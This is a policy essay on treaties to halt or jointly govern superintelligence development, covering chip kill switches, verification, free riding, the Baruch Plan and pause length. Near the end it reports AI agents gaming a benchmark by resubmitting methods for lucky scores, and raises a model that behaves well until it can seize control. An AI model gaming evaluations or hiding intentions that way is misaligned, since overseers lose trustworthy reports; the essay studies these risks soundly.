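Sabotage is probably the most believable coercive threat against a great power, because a government can carry it out secretly, which lets both sides avoid a public confrontation. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. That slowed the programme without ending it. An attack on American or Chinese data centres could well bring retaliation in kind.

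Military force is the least credible threat against a great power. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but neither target had nuclear weapons. Under the draft, countries would agree in advance not to treat a limited strike as aggression, but it's hard to believe that a nuclear power would honour that promise after its data centres were bombed. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept the use of force once they understand the danger. That might be true of the country considering a strike, but the country building the system evidently disagrees about the danger.

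A great power could also leave the treaty openly. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A small state might comply under pressure, but a great power leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to give up the equipment it needs.

### Giving countries an off switch

Finke plans for a regime in which great powers are "bound by only minor material factors" and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He chooses it because it is more pessimistic than the alternative, in which countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI and countries without it still gain from trading with each other, and he isn't sure that they will.

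Scher and colleagues' draft does not include shared off switches, but they describe several options. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or new chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an add-on for AI chips that would check and enforce agreed rules without revealing secrets. Its design would be fully public so every country could examine it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of chips that block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks.

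Threatening to withhold a licence would solve much of the credibility problem. Withholding one is quick, reversible and far less likely to start a war than an airstrike, so a nuclear power might take the threat seriously.

The hardware isn't ready, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design with thousands of security blocks spread across each chip, any of which would shut down an essential part of the chip if permission lapsed. New chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of such mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, though they think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if officials already knew where those chips were.

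It's also unclear who should control the switch. If the United States and China can each act alone, either could cripple the other's economy during a dispute about something else. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, but if there are only two, the violator gets a veto. A vote among many countries would avoid both problems if the two most powerful states accepted that the others could outvote them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of political resistance as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

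A switch also wouldn't work on hidden chips that don't contain one. A country with its own factories could go back to making chips without switches, although *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that this would happen gradually and give others a chance to react.

### Could a government abuse the monitoring?

A system that tracks chips, inspects companies and interviews scientists could be very useful to a government that wants to control its citizens. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

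Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with very little public oversight. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They would limit any new powers through international control, narrow legal authority and transparency.

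The first part of this reply is hard to reconcile with their other views. A tiny group can rule through superintelligence only if somebody has solved alignment, and Scher and colleagues don't think developers are on track to do that. They think extinction is the more likely alternative to the treaty. The risk of extinction is still a strong reason to accept some surveillance, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that risk is small.

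The reply is more convincing for data centres than for research. The chip limit affects few individuals, and monitoring a company takes away little personal freedom. Checking a research ban means following particular people, questioning them about their work and possibly reading what they write on their computers. Baker and colleagues would guard against abuse partly by monitoring only very large operations, which use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips removes most of that protection.

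## How many countries and companies would have to take part

A country outside the regime could legally build what members had agreed not to build. The delay a coalition can achieve therefore depends on the most capable country it leaves out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal shares in Britain, Germany and Japan. Adding countries in order of computing power would leave weaker ones outside, but more governments would have to agree.

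| Who stops | Strongest outsider | Time for it to reach the level where members stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | China | 6 to 9 months |
| The United States and China | A rich country that can still buy chips | Perhaps two years, very uncertain |
| Those two and the chip-making states | A country with a stock of imported chips | Unknown; a decade or more if it needs its own chip industry |
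| Every country with large data centres | Hidden projects and small clusters | Depends on how cheap training becomes |

### One country stopping alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. Newer figures are similar. Finke uses a gap of about seven months, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), gives six to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months as Washington tightens its controls. If American companies' unreleased models are as strong as their employees say, the real lead is longer.

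A pause by a few companies would buy even less, because the first to catch up with them would probably be another American company.

China is much further behind in hardware than in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The paper identifies only two other Chinese sites likely to match that capacity. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site.

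According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. China's biggest sites are about that size now, which puts them a little over two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, the gap between the world's largest data centre and China's largest will grow from 14-fold to about 35-fold by then.

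Horinger could exceed the draft treaty's training cap in under four hours, so it is already far larger than a treaty violator would need.

### Whether followers would slow down

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are, partly because their developers also use chips in foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Its forecast for the end of 2027 is 2.8 million.

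Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

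The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, points out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. It thinks a cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. The steady gap is weak evidence of copying, since two countries that read the same papers and improve at the same rate would also stay the same distance apart. Still, researchers in Shanghai have warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

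If American companies stopped training but kept selling access to their models, Chinese developers could go on distilling until they caught up. Any slowdown would come after that. The delay before somebody builds superintelligence would then be:

delay = g + D × (1/s − 1)

Here g is the current gap in months, D is the months of ordinary progress between today's frontier and superintelligence, and s is the follower's speed once it passes that frontier, as a fraction of the leader's old speed. Suppose g is 7 and D is 24, which is purely a guess. If the follower matches the leader's old speed, an American halt delays superintelligence by seven months. If it advances at half that speed, the delay is 31 months. So the follower's speed could matter much more than the size of the gap.

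*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) offers a basis for guessing that speed. It puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one overall, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. Doubling a lab's compute doesn't double its research speed, so the 3.5-fold advantage might make research only 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that ratio, a Chinese lab working alone at the frontier would do research at about 53% of the American pace, and the halt would gain about 29 months.

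That number could easily change, because China could pool its companies' chips and a halt could lead more researchers to move there. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers work in America partly because they get more compute there. They would have less reason to stay if American labs couldn't use that compute for frontier research.

Parrack uses America's compute advantage to argue for slowing down rather than stopping. The United States could cap the compute its labs spend on research, let China catch up somewhat, and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. But Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the secrets behind them.

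### The United States and China

A deal between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the world's AI supercomputing. Scher and colleagues tentatively estimate that the next closest country would likely catch up in a couple of years without wider enforcement.

A third country could need much less time. Anyone can download open-weight models that trail the best public ones by only a few months, so it wouldn't have to start two years behind. Some of the engineers whose work the treaty had banned would be looking for jobs. Construction needn't take long either, since Finke cites a plan to build a gigawatt-scale data centre in 12 months.

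Getting past the frontier would be harder. The remaining tenth of the world's capacity is split among many countries, none with much experience leading AI development. They would also have no newer American or Chinese models to learn from. How fast they progressed would depend mostly on whether anyone sold them chips.

### Adding the states that make chips

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea as the allies whose companies matter most for making advanced chips. These countries would add little computing power to the coalition, but their participation would allow it to cut off the supply of these chips to everyone outside.

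China's experience suggests that replacing that supply is very hard. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia and think it's unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

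A smaller country would presumably do worse. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A country cut off from every supplier would face much the same task, though it could keep using the chips it already had.

Finke assumes a different coalition of NATO members and China. He expects them to press other states to join, and thinks every country able to host frontier development would probably sign. He still assumes that some of these countries don't, to show that his proposals for ending the agreement would work even in this worse case.

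His coalition includes the Netherlands and Germany, but not Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. It would control important chip-making equipment without controlling the factories that make most advanced chips and memory.

Finke worries most that an outsider might acquire enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. Members would want to be free to leave in time to stay ahead, so he recommends four months' notice, compared with a year in MIRI's draft. Even without an exit clause, he thinks members might argue that a capable outsider was a fundamental change of circumstances, which international law sometimes accepts as grounds for leaving. One outsider could therefore break up the treaty by acquiring enough chips, even before training a model.

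### Free riding and minimum participation

No world government can force states to keep their treaties, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that countries would join and keep out of self-interest. He found in two models that such treaties can achieve little.

Suppose that whenever one of ten countries adopts a restraint, it loses 10 and every country, itself included, gains 4. If all ten adopt it, each has a net gain of 30. Three countries are the smallest group that gains by acting together, because each member nets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. The other seven each gain 12 without adopting the restraint. If a fourth country joined, its gain would fall from 12 to 6, so it stays out and free rides on the other three.

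A minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined, can help. If the minimum is ten, nobody gets anything until all ten sign. But the threat to abandon the treaty if one country refuses may not be believable, because the nine that had signed would each gain 26 by going ahead without the tenth.

Governments' incentives to join an AI treaty depend heavily on what they believe about superintelligence. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to build it while others hold back, though it might still leave them to pay for inspections. A government that expects to control superintelligence has more reason to stay out as others join, because it would face less competition. To be useful, the treaty's participation clause would also have to name particular countries, because a hundred other signatures wouldn't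 make up for the absence of China or Taiwan.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compares how two treaties tried to discourage free riding. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make extra cuts later. It could avoid those cuts by negotiating a looser limit for the next period, or by missing that limit too. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals instead bans trade in those chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. The threat was enough, and as of 2008 members had never had to carry it out. Rich countries also paid poorer countries' compliance costs, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007.

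A restraint regime could copy this by letting members sell chips, chip-making equipment and cloud access only to each other. Barrett explains that Montreal's threat to ban trade was credible because the ban would also stop production from moving to non-members. A chip ban would likewise make an outsider less dangerous even if it didn't persuade that outsider to join. Cloud access is an especially convenient reward because the provider keeps the chips and can cut off a country that leaves.

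Barrett also warns that more severe punishments tend to be less credible, and that an unfair treaty backed by trade restrictions may only provoke retaliation. Many governments might well call a treaty unfair if only the United States and China sat on its council.

The US government is already using much of this leverage to stay ahead. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the government and American labs acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation in a single month. Restoring access could be a valuable offer to China, but only if the Chinese government believed that the US wouldn't cut off access again for other reasons.

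The offer will also lose some of its value. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, so China would still want American chips.

### Middle powers acting first

Some advocates of restraint want middle powers to start without waiting for the United States or China. In the most ambitious version, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would stop exporting chips, memory and chip-making machines. The United States and China could keep training on the hardware they had, but their data centres couldn't keep doubling every seven months. A minimum participation clause would suit such a pact, because no supplier would have to give up its sales until the others did too.

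But these countries also need the superpowers. Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts. It's hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States to stop a technology that Washington considers vital to its security.

Middle powers could more easily agree to limit their own AI development and invite others to join. That would gain almost no time at first, since they have so little of the world's compute. But if the United States and China later made a deal, companies and researchers would have fewer places to move to.

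The same countries could also cooperate to develop AI faster. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build AI infrastructure together, and argues that they have limited time to pull ahead.

### Two signatures or nearly two hundred

Scher and colleagues say a halt has to extend to all countries. They think the United States and China could achieve this by bringing in or suppressing every other potential developer, provided both were worried enough about superintelligence.

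One reason to doubt this is their own estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The table gives Horinger's current capacity and cost, then what a country would later need to train an equally capable model in the same amount of time.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Cost at Horinger's current price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81,000 | $6.4 billion |
| 2 | 9,000 | $710 million |
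| 4 | 1,000 | $79 million |
| 6 | 111 | $9 million |

Few governments would spend $6.4 billion on such a project, especially if it meant defying both superpowers, but nearly any government and many companies could afford $79 million. By then the cluster would also be too small for satellites to spot reliably, so the regime would need the local government's help to find it. The number of countries that had to cooperate would rise from a handful to almost all.

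Two countries might be enough for a pause of a year or two. A halt lasting decades would need the chip-making countries to join almost immediately, and most other countries to join before training AI became cheap enough for their participation to matter.

Restricting research would slow this decline, but a research ban also needs wide participation. A university in one non-member country could publish a cheaper training method, and every hidden project could then use it.

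## A joint international project as the alternative to prohibition

A prohibition requires governments to give up more capable AI for little in return except safety, whereas a joint project would give them a share in that AI. States would pool their researchers, chips and money in one programme, divide the benefits, and forbid frontier development everywhere else. Most proposals for such a project aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do, and some aim at superintelligence after that.

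### Three designs

The most popular version is named after CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. According to GCSP, a Geneva security institute, Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and people have since used the name for quite different projects. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out a detailed European version. CFG's *CERN for AI* budgets €30–35 billion over three years. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies.

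A project that competes with the leading companies doesn't restrain them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of a joint project that would improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. Brundage, who supports a joint project, concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

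In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether the proposal is politically feasible.

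The philosopher William MacAskill proposes the third design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note published by Forethought. He models it on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and eight allies (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would found the project and hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

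| | CERN for AI (CFG) | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Any state; the US and China might lead | The nine founders; others, including China, can buy in |
| Voting | Member countries have final control, with advice from two expert boards | No voting rule proposed | By investment, with 52% for the US |
| Location | At most five places | One site in a neutral country such as Singapore | Half the computing power in the US, half in other founding countries |
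| Security | Open where responsible, secret where necessary | No internet connection; staff know only their own part of the work | Founders each hold part of the encrypted weights, and all have access to kill switches |
| Control of the finished AI | Member countries | The consortium, which shares the benefits | The organisation; major decisions need two thirds of the votes |
| Frontier work elsewhere | Continues | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Needs permission above 10^27 FLOP |

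The Intelsat design is the only one detailed enough to show who would be in charge. With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision it opposed. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders, so at least five allies would have to agree with the United States.

The note's draft treaty leaves out that second condition. The eight allies would hold 15% of the shares, countries that obey the rules would get 10%, and 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy those shares but couldn't vote with them. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, and the United States could make even the major decisions alone. Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently order one by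 itself, as long as it followed a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control voluntarily. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built the satellite network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. An interim agreement in 1964 gave the United States about 60% of the votes but required some allied support for important decisions. A permanent agreement later capped its share at 40%.

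But Intelsat never had to control a weapon, because armed forces set up their own satellites. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, which hardly mattered because it stayed small, but even a small rival AGI project could matter a great deal. The interim agreement is also a doubtful model. MacAskill would have members negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but by then whoever controlled the AGI might have no need to bargain.

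### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The nearest precedent for a joint project with a worldwide monopoly is the Atomic Development Authority, a United Nations body that an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in March 1946 to control nuclear energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the authority would have owned all uranium and thorium production and run every activity with military uses. States could still have operated power plants with fuel from the authority. The committee preferred ownership because it thought inspections alone would fail. It wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries so that no state would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

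Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, made it harsher. He demanded swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn.

Within days, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite sequence, in which countries would first destroy all atomic weapons, within three months, and the veto would remain. When the American plan came to a vote in December, ten countries supported it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

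The Soviet government had understandable reasons to refuse. Inspections would have revealed where its nuclear facilities were, making them easier to bomb. It also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority. But better terms probably wouldn't have won Stalin over, since he was already committed to building a bomb. American support was also weak, partly because many officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

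Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that clearer policymaking could have prevented it. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Yet they find it amazing that the talks got so far, and conclude that frightening technology and a sense of crisis can turn radical proposals into official policy. They warn that support for such proposals can be fleeting or cynical, and that negotiating has its own risks, such as giving away secrets. They also caution that this is a single case. They list military parity among the changes that might have saved the plan, because it would have made an even bargain easier to find.

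A less familiar problem with the plan is that uranium turned out to be much more common than people thought in 1946, so controlling the mines was no longer workable by the 1950s (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on the more modest job of regulation and oversight. Improved algorithms would similarly weaken an AI monopoly based on chips.

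### Joining and checking

The best political argument for a joint project is that it gives countries something to gain. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific breakthroughs, perhaps in medicine, which cost almost nothing to share with another member. A country with no hope of building frontier AI would get some influence over it, and the leader would benefit too. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that limits on development tend to shrink the leader's advantage, and that it would be hard to offer a country with a big lead anything valuable enough to make it accept them. A majority stake in the only AGI project might be valuable enough.

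A joint project would be much less attractive to China. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could buy shares, but the United States would hold most of the votes, which is close to what the Soviet Union feared in 1946. MAGIC could treat the two countries as equals, but they would then have to agree on how to run the most powerful laboratory in the world, whereas under a prohibition they would have much less to divide.

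Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, because states wouldn't keep the computing power that inspectors would otherwise watch. That is true if the project takes over nearly all advanced AI chips. If companies keep some of those chips to run existing services, MAGIC would need much the same inspections as MIRI's draft treaty, which sets the same training limit.

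The Intelsat design would be easier to verify than MIRI's, mainly because its limit is a thousand times higher. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach the Intelsat limit, compared with about a day to reach MIRI's. Inspectors could concentrate on very large sites, though a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could still reach the higher limit in about four months. However, the higher limit would also let anyone train models far more capable than MIRI would allow.

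### What happens if nobody can align it

The best argument for a prohibition is that it works even if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues reject joint development because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and an international body wouldn't either. Better security and fairer voting wouldn't help if the joint project couldn't control the system it built.

A supporter of MAGIC can reply that it would stop in that case. That is a good answer in principle, but it makes MAGIC a prohibition plus a laboratory. It also relies on the laboratory's staff and sponsors to admit failure after spending years and billions on the project.

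MacAskill answers that a project far ahead of everyone else can slow down, and that even a pause of a few months at the right time could be hugely valuable. To get that lead, he would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly give up that time for more control. This is a reasonable trade if alignment needs a few months of careful work on a nearly finished system. If it needs decades, the project would reach dangerous systems sooner, and its lead would give it far too little time to make them safe.

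### Capture and theft

A successful joint project would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that the organisation might seize power itself, or that a few states might capture it and shut out the rest. MacAskill considers a coalition safer than a project run by one government, since each member would demand protection from the others. But he lists abuse of power as a drawback of a coalition compared with regulated private companies. A prohibition gives inspectors and police more power, but not control of a superintelligence.

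A joint facility makes it easier to require keys from several major powers before any training run can start. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who suggest this safeguard, think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. They also suggest putting the facility where any major power could destroy it.

Neither safeguard would stop people from leaving with what they had learned. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrets can be kept. It's an odd example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information from that project to the Soviet Union. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Toby Ord concluded from the same history that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close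 behind.

A state that defects from a joint project could start from whatever the project had achieved, whereas one that defects from a prohibition starts roughly from the level at which everyone stopped. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They point out that if MAGIC learned to get the same capability from smaller models, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest ones. Sharing the benefits can also cause problems. Summerscales notes that some countries that received American help with peaceful nuclear technology, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons.

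One argument for a joint project is that its large lead would make cheating pointless, because an outsider couldn't catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues fear that a cap would instead keep many competitors just short of a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat. That is a real weakness of prohibition. But the project's lead deters cheating only while the project keeps advancing and nobody steals its model, so a long pause for safety would gradually weaken the deterrent.

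### Effects on the four routes

If both designs worked as intended, they would affect the four routes roughly as follows.

| Route | Prohibition | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Blocks new dangerous models even if alignment is unsolved | Helps if the project solves alignment or stops in time |
| War | Removes much of the reason to race, but rivals stay close together | Ends the race between members, but threatens any great power left outside |
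| Misuse | Prevents stronger tools, but leaves existing ones in circulation | Keeps stronger tools under guard, but a single theft could release them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Delays AI that could replace more people | Brings that AI sooner, but shares the profits |

The difference between a joint project and prohibition is clearest for gradual disempowerment, which a joint project could easily make worse. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's later systems to automate a large fraction of the work people now do. Sharing the profits would protect people's incomes but not the leverage their work gives them.

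### Starting with a ban

The two designs can also be combined. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a global compute cap with MAGIC as the only exception. MAGIC would study how to control powerful AI, and would go further only once world leaders and AI experts decided it was safe. States that want advanced AI would have a reason to accept the ban, because they would be promised a share of it later. Nobody would have to trust the project with a superintelligence at the start. The chip registers and inspections needed for the ban would also serve the project.

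The promise could also undermine the ban. If everyone expects development to resume, states will want their own experts and chips ready, which would help them break out of the ban. It would be safer to restrict the laboratory to safety research on existing models at first, and to vet its results before sharing them even with members, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest.

Governments would also be wise to settle the shares and votes at the beginning, while nobody is sure who will be ahead when the ban ends. If the United States and China were nearly equal in AI, that agreement would probably be easier to reach, as Zaidi and Dafoe's account of 1946 suggests, but harder to keep, for the reason Emery-Xu and colleagues give.

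Starting with a joint project that stops when it reaches dangerous capabilities, rather than with a ban, might appeal more to the United States. But the members would have to stop just when the reward seemed closest, so the rule for handling disagreements would be crucial. Under the Intelsat design, the American majority could apparently continue training over the other members' objections unless one of them used a kill switch. If a ban came first and could become a joint project only with the consent of both the United States and China, a disagreement would leave the ban in place.

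## AI takeover: buying time and solving alignment

A restraint regime blocks AI takeover more directly than it blocks any other route to catastrophe, because nobody builds an AI capable of takeover while it lasts. The protection ends when the regime does. Unless researchers have learned to align superintelligence by then, the danger will be at least as large as when governments signed the treaty.

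### A permanent ban and a pause

A permanent ban works even if alignment is impossible, but it has to hold forever. A pause only has to last until researchers solve alignment, but it achieves little if they don't.

The table shows how likely a regime is to survive if its chance of collapse is the same every year.

| Annual chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
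|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The cultural plateau that Cappelen and colleagues describe would have to last for thousands of years. To have even a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, it could have only about a one in ten thousand chance of collapsing each year. No arms treaty is old enough to show that this is possible.

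Most proposals ask for much less. Greenblatt's most cooperative plan allows ten years for safety work, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty of unlimited duration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

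The value of a pause depends on how much it lowers the risk of AI takeover afterwards. Suppose that risk is 50% today and ten years of research would cut it to 10%. If the pause has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and research cut short doesn't lower the risk at all, the pause lowers the overall risk to about 17%. If even the full ten years of research achieves nothing, the risk is still 50% when the pause ends.

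### What researchers could do with the time

AI can already do some alignment research, which could make a pause more productive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests).

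Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote short papers proposing training methods, and tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. Results were averaged so that failing to improve on any one benchmark gave a score of zero. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about an extra benchmark that checked whether the improvements carried over. The top method beat the original model on that benchmark for all ten problems. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

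Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

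The experiment most relevant to superintelligence had a weaker model align a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* treats this setup as a stand-in for humans overseeing AI smarter than themselves. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the two models were close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about supervising a far more capable AI.

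People already know how to measure all of these problems. A model that behaved well until it could seize control might pass every benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that agents can't work on failures nobody has a test for, and that failures that only appear over days of work will take much longer to study. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues caught these cases, but their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

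AI is much worse at the judgment that hard-to-measure research depends on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and scored them against experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Most models were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at general agentic tasks. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

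*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work researchers went on to publish. The models could identify the topics people were working on but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts marked the AI proposals down most on their likelihood of success.

If this pattern persists, AI will shorten the necessary pause by less than its speed suggests. Suppose solving alignment would take 20 years at today's pace, and half of that work is measurable. If AI does the measurable half ten times faster, the total falls to 11 years. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the total is still 10.1 years. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human judgment. A much shorter pause might then be enough.

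### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A halt also stops researchers from studying more advanced AI, which they might need to do to solve alignment. In a 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose argued that theorising before there were interesting AI systems had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of this theorising was right and had anticipated the direction of later research.

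One proposal is to keep developing AI and pause just before it becomes dangerous. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help with their work. He suggests that safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slower for several years. This timetable is an assumption, but the general idea is plausible.

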